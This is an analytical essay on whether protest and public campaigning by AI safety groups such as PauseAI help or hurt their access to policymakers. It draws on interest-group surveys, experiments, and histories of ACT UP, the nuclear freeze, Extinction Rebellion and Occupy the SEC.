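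Another part of PauseAI's argument applies more directly to access. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, used to work in quantitative finance, where he saw that fund managers who lost money along with everybody else kept their clients, while those who lost money alone did not. Politicians may think about AI risk in the same way. The first minister to meet a group that warns of human extinction risks looking foolish, but the tenth does not. If campaigning makes the concern seem normal, it reduces the damage from embarrassment as well as increasing the harm to officials from refusing. In the invented example, halving the damage from 10 to 5 would double the chance of embarrassment an official could tolerate, even if refusing still did the official no harm.

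Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that public campaigning and quiet work within institutions help each other, and that public pressure would make the quiet work easier. At the time, organisations that tested AI models for dangerous abilities depended on the companies' goodwill for access to the models. Elmore suggested that with enough public pressure, companies might beg for testing to relieve the pressure from the government and the public.

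Elmore's main example was animal welfare, where she had worked. The Humane League negotiates with food companies over how they treat animals, but it also holds protests. The Good Food Institute welcomed an investment by the meat company Tyson Foods in a meat-substitute firm while the Humane League was targeting Tyson on social media. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get into institutions. She therefore thought people exaggerated the danger that inexperienced campaigners would upset relationships in Washington.

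The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on Elmore's own experience and mostly concerns companies. A food company loses customers if a campaign damages its name and can end the campaign by changing suppliers, whereas a government department has no customers to lose and can't grant a worldwide pause in AI development on its own. Elmore also wrote that if Donald Trump took up the phrase "Pause AI", his opponents might reject the idea overnight. This risk matters more with politicians than with companies, because a campaign associated with one party could make that party's politicians keener to meet the group and the other party's less so.

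### What followed the 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 demanded a pause that neither the US nor the British government wanted, but it may have helped the institute gain access to both. That October, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, took part in one of the closed forums on AI that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, organised for senators. In November, the institute was on the British government's list of participants at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

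The invitations show that the institute was not blacklisted for publicly calling for a halt to the most advanced AI work. They are much weaker evidence that the letter led officials to invite it, because officials had other reasons to want advice on AI that year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable successor, GPT-4, about a week before the date on the letter. Governments that had paid little attention to AI risk were suddenly looking for people who had thought about it.

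The British list is a rough check, because it also included research organisations that had not campaigned publicly, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, so a group evidently did not need an open letter to be included. The letter may still have helped the institute, but the institute already had some standing. It had published proposals for the EU's AI Act in 2021, and Tegmark was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some of the best-known researchers in AI had also signed the letter, so officials could have seen it more as expert advice than as a popular campaign.

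The polls also don't show whether the letter won over voters and so made it riskier for officials to refuse access. In the week after its release, the polling company YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities later found 51%. Because both polls were taken after the letter came out, they show that the institute's demand was popular but not that the letter made it so. Estimating the letter's effect on access would require comparing the institute with a similar group that stayed quiet, and knowing how often officials had invited each of them before March 2023.

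### Whether officials believe the support is real

Pressure works only if officials believe that the people behind it are who they seem to be. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues that an organised movement would make officials doubt this. He says a politician who hears from 5,000 people worried about AI cares mainly because they suggest that many more voters feel the same. If it turns out that a few donors paid to recruit and organise them, the politician can no longer take them as a sign of what other voters think.

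Leicht's example is a proposal that would have stopped American states from regulating AI, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill in 2025. He thinks opposition from the populist right, led by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, persuaded senators that ordinary people objected, and that the proposal's supporters had no good answer. If AI safety groups had first spent money building a movement on the right, he argues, the supporters could have dismissed the calls to senators' offices as those groups' work. Leicht says PauseAI's part in the fight was too small to give them that opportunity. He also claims senior officials in the Trump administration already track AI safety funding and dismiss advice they can link to the main donors.

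If Leicht is right, exposure could leave a group worse off than if it had never campaigned. In the invented example, suppose the official learns that a campaign was manufactured. The group no longer brings any legitimacy and the official loses nothing by refusing to meet, so the only reason to meet is the group's information, worth 3. The highest chance of embarrassment the official will accept falls to 0.1, below the 0.3 accepted before the campaign. Leicht also worries that the damage would spread to other AI safety groups through guilt by association.

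One critic, the host of a YouTube channel about AI risk, accused Leicht of wanting to keep the public out of a decision about their own children's lives, and said that politicians would do nothing without mass pressure. Leicht replied that he objected only to organisations deliberately building a movement, not to people getting involved. He added that if the public cares as much as the critic believes, nobody needs to build one.

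Needing help to organise doesn't prove that people's concern is fake. Plenty of people can care about something without any of them writing to a politician, since each has little to gain from doing it alone. An industry with billions of dollars at stake doesn't have this problem. PauseAI's leaders likewise say that interests spread across many people need somebody to organise them, while concentrated interests organise themselves.

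Leicht adds to the earlier worry that public commitments make a group inflexible. He says movements hold together around fixed demands, but the right AI policy changes as the technology does. A movement formed around a particular limit on computing power would by now be demanding something unworkable. His example of a campaign that succeeded with a fixed demand was the one for Britain to leave the EU. One reader replied that much of the same coalition had since regrouped around new demands under the same leader, but doubted that such movements lead to good policy.

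Leicht doesn't measure how often officials discount organised support, and Judge-Lord's findings suggest that they don't always do so. Organisations had mobilised the great majority of the comments in that data, yet members of Congress still became more likely to get involved when groups ran campaigns. But the groups behind those campaigns were mostly large national organisations that lobbied year after year, and a legislator might be more suspicious of a new group with a handful of donors. An AI safety group could reduce that suspicion by publishing a list of its funders and sending constituents to meet their own legislators.

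## What surveys and experiments show about campaigning and access

Surveys of interest groups mostly find that groups that campaign have more contact with government than quieter ones, the opposite of what we would expect if officials routinely shut campaigners out. A particularly detailed survey comes from Denmark, where officials have traditionally settled many policies with unions, employers and other organised interests, so a group that upset them could lose a lot. For *Magtens midler*, Binderkrantz (2005) sent a questionnaire to every national interest group in the country, from trade unions to hobby associations, and 1,229 of them (70%) completed it.

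The questionnaire covered four kinds of activity. Contact with the administration included answering consultations, sitting on public committees, and approaching civil servants or the minister. Contact with parliament mostly meant approaching its committees and the parties' spokespeople. Media work ranged from phoning journalists to buying newspaper advertisements. Mobilisation was either conventional, such as urging supporters to write to decision-makers, or confrontational, which covered demonstrations, petitions, strikes and civil disobedience. Each group reported how often it did these things and how important it considered them, and Binderkrantz combined the answers into scores.

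The table shows the correlation between groups' scores for campaigning and their scores for direct contact. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative number means groups that did more of one tended to do less of the other.

| Type of campaigning | Contact with the administration | Contact with parliament |
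|---|---|---|
| Media work | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Conventional mobilisation | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confrontational mobilisation | 0.02 | 0.26 |

None of the correlations is negative, and all except the 0.02 are statistically significant. Groups that worked hard on the press also tended to work hard on civil servants, and this tendency was stronger for members of parliament. However, how much a group demonstrated was almost unrelated to how much contact it had with the administration. The difference between the two columns fits the earlier suggestion that elected politicians have more to gain than civil servants from meeting visible campaigners.

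These scores mostly measure involvement, but Binderkrantz also measured what she called a privileged position, which is closer to access. It depended on whether officials sent a group bills for comment, asked it to sit on committees, and involved it in choosing those committees' other members and topics. She used regressions to estimate how a privileged position related to campaigning among groups alike in type, political staff, membership, policy area and breadth of interests.

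Privileged groups campaigned more. Each extra point on the index of privileged position went with about 0.12 of a point more media work and the same increase in conventional mobilisation. The estimate for confrontational mobilisation was slightly negative (−0.02) but indistinguishable from zero. Binderkrantz concludes in *Interest Group Strategies* (2005) that, contrary to what the older literature had assumed, lacking a privileged position does not lead groups to turn to the media and mobilisation.

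### The groups that the averages hide

Few Danish groups used confrontational tactics. Over 70% considered lawful demonstrations unimportant to their work, and 92% thought the same of strikes, civil disobedience and illegal action. Fewer than 2% made fairly frequent use of at least two of four tactics (the three confrontational kinds and paid advertisements). Among these groups, which numbered at most about two dozen, Binderkrantz did find the expected conflict. Those that used confrontational tactics more made less use of several ways of approaching the administration. Many of them appeared from their names to be far-left, and she thought they probably avoided officials on principle.

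A group such as Stop AI may have more in common with those two dozen than with the other 1,200. PauseAI is harder to place because it asks supporters to write to politicians, which is conventional mobilisation in the Danish survey, but also marches, which is confrontational. Anyone who cites the survey as evidence that campaigning is compatible with access therefore needs to specify the tactic. The evidence is encouraging for press work and letter-writing, but it shows neither benefit nor harm from street protest in dealings with the administration.

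Among cause groups, which work for a goal beyond their members' own interests, 15% scored above the median on parliamentary contact, media work and mobilisation but below it on contact with the administration. Only 2% of unions, business associations and associations of public institutions did. One possible explanation, from exchange theory, is that cause groups have less to offer civil servants. Another is that they prefer politicians and the public as an audience for broad moral goals. A further 19% of cause groups scored above the median on all four activities, including contact with the administration.

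The survey also recorded what groups usually do, but not when they do it. Binderkrantz cites Danish research in which groups kept quiet while they negotiated closely with officials, then went back to the press if the result looked unacceptable. A group that did this would score high on both contact and campaigning, yet officials might have ended the talks immediately if it had gone to the newspapers halfway through. Contact and campaigning could therefore be positively correlated across groups even if there were a strict rule against campaigning at particular moments.

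Researchers elsewhere in Europe have studied the same choice. Beyers (2004) found that the institutions European associations dealt with significantly affected whether and how the associations combined public strategies with inside lobbying. Dür and Mateo (2013), in *Gaining access or going public*, studied interest groups' strategies in five European countries. Such research is meant to explain why some groups campaign more than others. It is less useful for learning what happens to a group's access after it campaigns.

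### Whether campaigners get the policies they want

On 7 October 2010, Greenpeace activists climbed the flagpoles outside the European Parliament, and dozens of volunteers handcuffed themselves and blocked members' way. They wanted to change a proposed EU law on radioactive waste. FORATOM, which represented the European nuclear industry, lobbied on the same proposal almost entirely through direct contact with policymakers. Greenpeace also had private meetings with EU officials, so physically obstructing politicians did not cut off all its access. It is unclear whether Greenpeace would have had more meetings without the protest.

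*Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018) examines which lobbyists achieved their goals on 78 EU policy proposals, using media coverage and interviews with more than 200 people who had worked on the proposals. Outside lobbying was not in itself more or less successful than inside lobbying. It succeeded when the lobbyist's position had popular endorsement in media debates and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition with other organised interests.

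De Bruycker (2016), in *David and Goliath in Brussels*, gives similar advice. Groups with a popular position do substantially better if they work through the media, while those with an unpopular one are generally better off lobbying privately. De Bruycker and Beyers measured endorsement within media debates rather than support in polls, so the polls in which most Americans supported a pause don't by themselves show that an AI safety group should campaign. A demand can do well in a poll and still appear in the newspapers mainly alongside experts who call it unrealistic.

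Success in this sense is closer to influence than to access, but it isn't quite influence, because a group also succeeds when officials already intended to do what it wanted. Success also doesn't show how the result came about. A popular campaign might persuade officials to invite the group in, or frighten them into changing the law without speaking to it. The Brussels findings therefore give campaigners some reason to hope for results, but they don't show whether campaigning makes it easier or harder to get a meeting.

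### How a positive correlation can hide a cost

Suppose a researcher surveys 100 groups, 50 rich and 50 poor. Rich groups can afford both a campaign and a staff of policy experts, so 40 of them campaign, compared with 10 of the poor groups. Officials like expertise and dislike campaigns, and they grant access as follows.

| | Campaigners with access | Other groups with access |
|---|---|---|
| Rich groups | 28 of 40 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
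| Poor groups | 2 of 10 (20%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All groups | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Among rich groups, those that campaign are ten percentage points less likely to have access than those that don't, and the same is true among poor groups. A researcher who saw only the bottom row, which combines the two, would find that campaigners were 20 points more likely to have access. The correlation between campaigning and access would be 0.2, positive like most of the Danish ones. This happens because four-fifths of the campaigners are rich, and being rich raises a group's chance of access by 50 points.

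Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and call a factor like wealth, which affects both campaigning and access, a confounder. The remedy here is to compare campaigners with other groups that have the same mix of rich and poor. If half of each were rich and half poor, campaigners would have an average access rate of 45%, halfway between 70% and 20%, and the other groups would average 55%. The campaigners' ten-point disadvantage would be visible again.

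The Danish data partly fit this pattern. Groups with more political staff had more contact with the administration and also did more media work, so staffing could produce a positive correlation between contact and media work even if officials resented publicity. Staffing explains mobilisation less well. Once Binderkrantz took into account how widely a group's interests ranged and how politicised its field was, staff numbers no longer predicted how much it mobilised its supporters. Privileged groups also did more media work than other groups with similar numbers of staff, so money and personnel can't be the whole explanation.

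Researchers can only control for what their survey measured, though, and many other things affect access. Eising (2007) uses a survey of business associations, including German, British and French ones, and links access to the EU institutions to the institutional context, to what officials and groups need from each other, and to the groups' structures as well as their strategies. Labanino and Dobbins (2023), in *The Macro-Political Context and Interest Groups' Access to Policymakers*, studied energy, health and higher education groups in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. Groups had better access where more parties shared the seats in parliament, and worse access where governments had closed down public deliberation. Access also depended on the expertise a group could provide and its cooperation with other groups.

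Labanino and Dobbins also describe earlier research in which each group had less access when more groups were active in its field. If public concern leads to both larger marches and many new AI safety organisations, officials have to divide the same number of free hours among more groups. Each group might then get fewer meetings during a period of protest simply because more groups are seeking them, and someone studying AI could easily mistake this for an effect of the protests.

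Confounding can therefore make campaigning look better or worse than it is. For AI safety, the most important confounder is probably the demand for a halt to frontier development, because officials may refuse to discuss a halt with anyone, and the groups that demand one may also be the most likely to march. To separate the effect of the demand from the effect of marching, a researcher would need some groups that demand a halt without marching and some that march for better reporting rules, and there may be very few of either.

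### When the closed door comes first

Even comparing groups with identical money, expertise and demands would not show whether a group lost access because it protested or protested because it had lost access. Saunders and colleagues' survey of London groups also left this question open.

In *Fight or flight*, Junk, Crepaz and Aizenberg (2023) tested the second possibility with an experiment. In June and July 2020, between Europe's first wave of COVID-19 and an expected second, they asked interest organisations in nine European countries and at EU level to imagine that the second wave had arrived. About 7,000 organisations received the survey and just over 1,400 completed it.

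In the scenario, contacting politicians would be either not particularly hard or extremely hard, and the government's restrictions would last either two months or a year. The researchers randomly assigned each organisation to one of the four resulting versions, with roughly 350 organisations reading each. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely their organisation was to take various actions. Because assignment was random, the rich or radical organisations were unlikely to be concentrated in one version.

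| Likely response | Effect of extremely difficult access | Effect of year-long restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Put political work on hold | +0.63 | No clear effect |
| Put more resources into political work | No clear effect | +0.35 |
| Run public or media campaigns | No clear effect | +0.59 |
| Engage in protest | +0.27 | +0.56 |

Being denied access made protest more likely, which is direct evidence that exclusion can cause campaigning. The effect was small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary), and was statistically significant only among organisations that had actually had little or no access since the pandemic began. Junk and colleagues suggest that existing ties to policymakers may keep a group from radicalising. The evidence that exclusion led to protest was weaker still when they split the sample by country.

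In the experiment, being denied access had a larger effect on how likely organisations were rated to stop than on how likely they were to protest. Both effects matter equally for interpreting the Danish survey. A group that marches because officials excluded it appears in the data as a campaigner without access, which makes campaigning look harmful to access, while one that gives up appears as a quiet group without access, which makes campaigning look harmless. Exclusion can therefore bias the correlation in either direction. We can't tell from the experiment which bias is larger in practice, because a change of 0.63 in a likelihood rating can't be converted into the number of organisations that would actually stop.

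In the right-hand column, longer restrictions, which represented a more serious threat to the organisation's interests, increased the likelihood of protest about twice as much as losing access did. A frightening event such as the attack on Hugging Face could likewise lead an AI safety group to march more and make officials more eager to meet it. Marches and meetings would then rise together in the group's records, even if each march had lost the group a meeting.

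These results all come from what people said their organisations would do in an imagined pandemic. Four-fifths of the organisations that received the survey did not complete it, and a question meant to check whether respondents had taken in the scenario worked badly. The scenario didn't explain why politicians were hard to reach. Junk and colleagues tentatively expect organisations to react similarly to more targeted barriers. But a group that believes a minister has singled it out for criticising him may be angrier, and more inclined to protest, than one that blames a pandemic for its lack of access.

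### Measuring access by experiment

An experiment that answers the main question would have to vary the campaign and observe the effect on access. Experiments on lobbying are rare, but Junk and colleagues list one that provides a model, a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016) on requests for meetings with US congressional offices. A design like this has an advantage over the Belgian experiments on protest size because it measures how offices respond to real requests, while the Belgian experiments relied on what politicians said they would do.

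An AI safety group could adapt the idea after holding a march that few politicians noticed. It would email many legislators to ask for a meeting, choosing at random which emails mention the march. Every email would be truthful and come from the same group, with the same staff and demands. If the offices told about the march accepted less often, the march would be the reason. The group could also record whether the legislator or a junior aide attended, how long the meeting lasted, and whether a second one followed.

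It would have to send a lot of emails. Suppose that 40% of offices accept when the email leaves out the march, and that mentioning it reduces this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of offices needed in each half of the experiment is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The total of just over 700 is more than the 535 members of the US Congress or the 650 of the House of Commons. Detecting a penalty of 20 points would take about 160 offices. An experiment in a single legislature could therefore rule out a severe penalty but might well miss a moderate one. This kind of experiment is impossible in the French executive, where the CeSIA co-founder thinks three or four people matter.

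The coin toss also tests only part of what a campaign does. It works if the office hasn't already heard about the march, but then the march puts no pressure on the office. The experiment would measure officials' fear of being embarrassed by the group but largely miss the political risk of refusing a group that voters have heard of, so it would probably make campaigning look worse than it is. A better version would randomise the campaign itself. A group with enough volunteers could list 200 constituencies, hold public events in a random half of them, and then ask all 200 legislators for a meeting.

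No group can do that with ministers, since a country has only one minister responsible for AI at a time. Researchers would instead have to follow groups over several years and compare changes in their access. Suppose two similar groups each had six ministerial meetings last year. One then holds a large march and has eight meetings this year, while the other stays quiet and has ten. The marching group's own records show a gain of two meetings, but the comparison suggests it would have gained four without the march, because interest in the subject had risen generally.

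That estimate is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have had ten meetings. If the marchers marched because the minister's office had already stopped returning their calls, they would have had fewer meetings than the other group anyway, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the difference to the march. The researcher would therefore also want to know about the months before the march, including the requests that the minister turned down. Ministerial meeting records leave those out, so the groups would have to log every request they made.

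## How protesters gained seats with regulators in other fields

The American AIDS movement is one of the few protest movements whose records are good enough to trace their access over several years. *Impure Science*, by the sociologist Epstein (1996), draws on interviews with activists, researchers and officials, and the drug regulator that the activists targeted has published its own accounts. The movement's best-known group, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), formed in New York in 1987. One of its founders, the playwright Larry Kramer, called government AIDS researchers murderers in *An Open Letter to Dr. Anthony Fauci*, published in The Village Voice. By the summer of 1990, Fauci had agreed to give activists places on the committees that planned the government's drug trials.

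### The protest at the drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. Klein, who worked for the agency in the 1980s, writes in *The AIDS Crisis and FDA, 30 Years Later* that people with AIDS then lived for 6 to 18 months after diagnosis. A drug that took years to test would come too late for them.

On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They wanted patients to have drugs as soon as early trials showed the drugs were safe, and an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) reports that six protesters briefly got into the building and that nearly 175 people were arrested, while Epstein puts the number of arrests at 200.

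Two weeks later, ACT UP members met with FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in the New York chapter, recalled that they picked about five issues for the meeting instead of going through forty demands. They knew the subject well because, to prepare for the protest, the chapter had written a 35-page handbook on how the FDA approved drugs and what was wrong with the process.

The timing suggests that the protest won the meeting, and Michigan Public (2019) reports that the FDA had earlier refused even to discuss ACT UP's request for an experimental drug. But the agency was already in contact with the wider movement. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, was arguing with FDA officials in private meetings. In July 1988 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, went to a gay and lesbian health conference where ACT UP demonstrators filled the front rows, and announced that patients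 could import small amounts of unapproved drugs. These contacts suggest that the October protest at most expanded access the movement already had. They don't show how officials would have treated a movement that stayed quiet, because ACT UP had been campaigning against the FDA since 1987.

It is also hard to say how much the protest changed policy. Nine days afterwards, the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* reported a quicker approval procedure, but the agency could hardly have drafted it in that time. FDA (2018) credits the protest with pushing the agency towards rules on accelerated approval. But Epstein describes conservatives, including some in the White House, who had long wanted to loosen the FDA's control over drug companies, so powerful people already favoured the kind of change the protesters wanted.

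A permanent seat took much longer. The FDA consults advisory committees of outside experts before it decides on many drugs. Klein recalls activists flying in from San Francisco to speak at hearings that began at 8:30 in the morning, before anyone had presented the evidence. Some blew whistles and shouted in frustration. Lee Zwanziger, the committee's executive director, moved the public's slot to later in the day. Activists still could not see the confidential documents, so she suggested paying them as consultants, which allowed them to sign a confidentiality agreement. This addressed the fear of leaks that can make officials wary of campaigners.

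That arrangement grew into a programme of about 300 patient representatives covering more than 200 diseases. FDA's *Learn more about Patient Engagement* dates the first representative on an advisory committee to 1993, while another FDA timeline gives 1991. Both date representatives' voting rights to 1996. The first seat came about three to five years after the protest, and the vote about eight years after.

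### Places on the research committees

ACT UP meanwhile turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research and run trials but don't decide which drugs companies may sell. Faster approval was little help if few promising drugs reached the FDA. Anthony Fauci directed the NIH institute responsible for AIDS treatments. A network of academic researchers, the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, largely chose which treatments to test, and activists wanted seats on its committees.

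Fauci was talking to activists long before he gave them seats. In May 1987 several activists asked him to recommend the drug pentamidine to prevent a pneumonia that often killed people with AIDS. He refused because there was no evidence that it worked. By mid-1989 he had adopted ACT UP's proposal to supply experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. He attended an ACT UP meeting that October, and some of its leaders began having dinner with him at his deputy's house.

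Bernard's *Washington Post* article *Three decades before coronavirus, Anthony Fauci took heat from AIDS protesters* reports that Fauci wanted activists in the planning meetings, but that ACT UP's tactics had put other scientists off. This is unusually direct testimony that campaigning can make access harder to get. In late 1989, after activists had pushed their way into one of the network's meetings, officials proposed a new advisory group that would meet the researchers every quarter but stay out of the committees' closed sessions, and ACT UP refused the compromise.

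In March 1990, after months without progress, Peter Staley of ACT UP warned Fauci over dinner that the group would hold a huge demonstration outside his building. Fauci tried to talk him out of it. On 21 May about a thousand people marched onto the NIH campus with coloured smoke and mock coffins, and police arrested 82 of them. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Storm the NIH* lists places on research committees among the protesters' demands. Fauci told the *Post* that the protest was "not helpful", and an editorial the next day accused ACT UP of harassing scientists. A month later he told Mark Harrington, an ACT UP leader, that activists could join. The network opened all its meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a regular committee seat.

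Fauci already favoured letting activists in before the protest, but it may have helped him overrule the researchers who did not. In *Demonstrating Discontent, May 21, 1990* (Anderson, 2017), Staley says the protest showed the people who changed their minds how important the goal was to ACT UP. Fauci feared at the time that it would alienate them further. The order of events supports Staley's account, because months of friendly dinners had produced only the weaker offer. But officials may have wanted a settlement by June anyway, because a large AIDS conference was due in San Francisco that month and more demonstrations were expected.

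When officials recall a decision they have become proud of, they may leave out how long it took and who forced it. Three years passed between Anthony Fauci's 1987 meeting with AIDS activists and the offer of committee seats. But in PinkNews' *Anthony Fauci visited gay saunas and bars to help understand how AIDS* (2021), he realises that the activists have a point, invites them to meet him, and puts them on committees after weeks of discussions.

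### What activists had besides protest

Demonstrations made officials pay attention, but *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) points out that they were a poor way to criticise the design of a particular trial. Activists had to learn the science to do that. Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list became a 50-page glossary for other members. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but Richman later came to see Harrington as an important contributor. Harrington therefore got a hearing before he had mastered the subject, though he might not have kept it if he hadn't gone on to learn the science.

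Activists also had information that officials needed. Trials often excluded patients who took other medicines, so some patients lied to get in. Others pooled their pills so that nobody would take only a placebo. Delaney told researchers in 1988 that the strict rules were ruining their data. Some experts on trial design already thought that trials should include the variety found among ordinary patients, and activists sided with them.

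Community doctors and activists produced some of the missing evidence themselves. After Fauci declined to recommend pentamidine in 1987, groups in New York and San Francisco tested it. In 1989 the FDA approved the drug for preventing pneumonia, its first approval based solely on data from community-based research.

Researchers also could not run trials without patients. Epstein argues that researchers had to deal with activists because activists could speak for the patients, who had to enrol and follow the trial rules. This power did not depend on disruption, and most protest groups have nothing like it.

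Many of the activists were ill themselves or had watched friends die, which made it hard for officials to tell them the subject was none of their business. The leading treatment activists were also mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, as were most of the researchers. By 1990 men from ACT UP were meeting Fauci's officials routinely. Women in the group who wanted to discuss how AIDS affected women got a meeting only after they held a sit-in at an official's office, telephoned constantly and threatened to come back, according to Maxine Wolfe, one of the women. Officials later held a national conference on women and HIV.

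The men and women both belonged to ACT UP and approached the same officials, so the group's confrontational reputation can't explain why their access differed. Personal relationships, social similarity and the subjects they raised may all have contributed. If Wolfe's account is accurate, the sit-in got the women a meeting after ordinary requests had failed.

### The split over working with officials

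The new seats soon divided ACT UP. Women in the New York chapter, angry at how easily the men mixed with officials, proposed a six-month halt to face-to-face meetings. Harrington could not believe that a faction would reject the seats they had all fought for. He and the core of the chapter's Treatment & Data Committee left to form a smaller, more exclusive organisation, the Treatment Action Group (TAG).

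TAG soon had influence without a mass membership. For a 1992 report, Harrington and his colleague Gregg Gonsalves read every grant the NIH had made for AIDS research. Senator Ted Kennedy used the report as the basis for an amendment calling for a stronger office to coordinate the research. But TAG had inherited its seats and contacts from ACT UP, so its success doesn't show that a group could have started with expertise alone.

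Fauci had wanted activists to tone down their rhetoric in return for the seats, which raises the question of whether they were co-opted. Epstein found little or no evidence that the insiders had been co-opted in any fundamental sense, though their views moved closer to the researchers'. Some who had attacked strict trials came to want them because hopes of a quick cure had faded and they needed to know which drugs worked.

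Other activists lost access as the insiders gained it. Jason Heyman, who wanted the trials network to discuss alternative treatments, recalled that a prominent activist told him to leave the room at one meeting. Heyman described the insiders as a wall between people like him and the establishment. An official who gives a movement a seat can therefore hear from a narrower part of it than before.

### How typical ACT UP was

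People remember ACT UP because it succeeded, so its story is weak evidence of a protest group's usual chances. The sociologist William Gamson reduced this problem in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by sampling 53 American groups that had challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945, including many that failed. He recorded separately whether each group won "new advantages", meaning benefits it had been seeking, and "acceptance", meaning that its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for.

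Gamson's signs of acceptance were that the opponent consulted the group, negotiated with it, formally recognised it or included its members in the opponent's own organisation. This is close to access, although Gamson also counted employers' recognition of unions. About half the groups won acceptance and about half won new advantages. Most got both or neither, but roughly a fifth got one without the other. Gamson called acceptance without new advantages "co-optation" and new advantages without acceptance "preemption".

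Groups that used violence, or pressured opponents through means such as strikes and boycotts, tended to win more than those that did not. Groups that suffered violence without fighting back did badly. Gamson thought groups turned to violence when they were already strong and impatient, and he did not conclude that it caused their success. Fewer than ten groups in his sample had used it.

In *The Weakness of Organization* (1980), the sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data and argued that tactics made no real difference. In his view, success depended on whether a group wanted to replace its opponents. Groups that did almost always failed, while those with lesser aims usually won something eventually, often during a national crisis. Gamson disputed this, and a sample of 53 groups is too small to settle the matter. Goldstone's argument is more discouraging for a group seeking influence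 with AI companies than for one approaching regulators, because a ban on superintelligence would threaten the companies' plans but give regulators more to do.

### Protests that did not lead to a lasting seat

The American nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, had far more supporters than ACT UP. A disarmament rally in New York in June 1982 drew up to a million people, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year. *Social Movements and the Policy Process* (Rochon and Mazmanian, 1993) contrasts the movement with campaigners on hazardous waste, who gained a larger role in making policy. The paper considers gaining such a role a more promising route to influence than pressing for a particular policy from outside.

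The nuclear freeze movement had expertise, as Randall Forsberg, who wrote its founding appeal, was a trained defence analyst. But the government already had plenty of weapons experts, and presidents and their advisers handled arms talks largely in secret. Arms control had no equivalent of the FDA's advisory committees, where a campaigner could be given a seat.

Politicians responded more quickly to Extinction Rebellion. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads and a bridge in central London for more than a week, and police arrested over 1,000 people. Within days of the blockades ending, the group's representatives met the environment secretary, Michael Gove, and leading Labour politicians. The blockades may have prompted these meetings, but school strikes and a visit to parliament by the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg had also put climate change in the news that month.

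The meetings did not give Extinction Rebellion a permanent role. Gove would not declare a climate emergency, as the group wanted him to, although the House of Commons approved a Labour motion declaring one the next day. Parliamentary committees later commissioned a citizens' assembly on climate change, but it could only advise. Extinction Rebellion had wanted the government to follow an assembly's decisions.

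Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests, was named after the Securities and Exchange Commission. In February 2012 it sent financial regulators a 325-page comment on the draft Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Some of the group's members had worked in finance and could discuss the exemptions line by line. The regulators cited the comment repeatedly when they published the final rule in December 2013.

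The citations show that officials took the group's expertise seriously even though the group began in a protest camp. But the letter was a form of involvement rather than access, and it gave the group no continuing role after the regulators finished the rule.

### Conditions for a lasting seat

ACT UP's case differed from the others in four ways. Officials had a specific decision to make, the activists knew something officials needed to know, some activists could negotiate, and officials had formal seats to give them.

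| Group | Specific decision pending | Knowledge officials lacked | Able to negotiate | Formal place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT UP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasting committee seats |
| Nuclear freeze | Not one open to outsiders | Little | Some leaders | No | Few places in policymaking |
| Extinction Rebellion, 2019 | Mostly broad demands | Little | Some leaders | No | Meetings with politicians |
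| Occupy the SEC | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Citations in the final rule |

Only one of the four cases succeeded, so the table can't show that all the conditions are necessary. ACT UP also had other advantages, most importantly patients' control over whether trials could recruit. Occupy the SEC came closest to matching ACT UP, which suggests that knowledge and a pending decision are not enough when regulators have no seat to offer a group afterwards.

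AI safety groups partly meet the condition that a regulator has a decision pending. The EU's AI Act leaves officials to work out how companies should test and report on their models, and groups can comment on that. But no single regulator can decide on the international pause that PauseAI wants. ACT UP also had sweeping aims, but it could divide them into requests that one agency could grant, such as moving a public hearing to later in the day.

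Research organisations that can design or criticise a test of an AI model meet the condition on knowledge better than protest groups do. But AIDS patients knew things about the trials that researchers did not, and AI safety groups have no similar advantage because AI companies know the most about their own systems. Former employees of those companies may be the nearest equivalent to the patients. AI safety groups also lack the patients' power over recruitment, since a company can test a model without campaigners' cooperation. They lack the patients' special standing too, because a danger to everyone gives campaigners no better claim to a seat than anyone else has.

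Some AI safety groups have people who can negotiate. CeSIA and ControlAI already deal with officials, and PauseAI's German branch has a lobbyist. The difficulty is finding a concession they could accept. For people with AIDS, getting one drug a year earlier was worthwhile even if the rest of the system stayed the same, but a group committed to a pause may see little value in a smaller concession.

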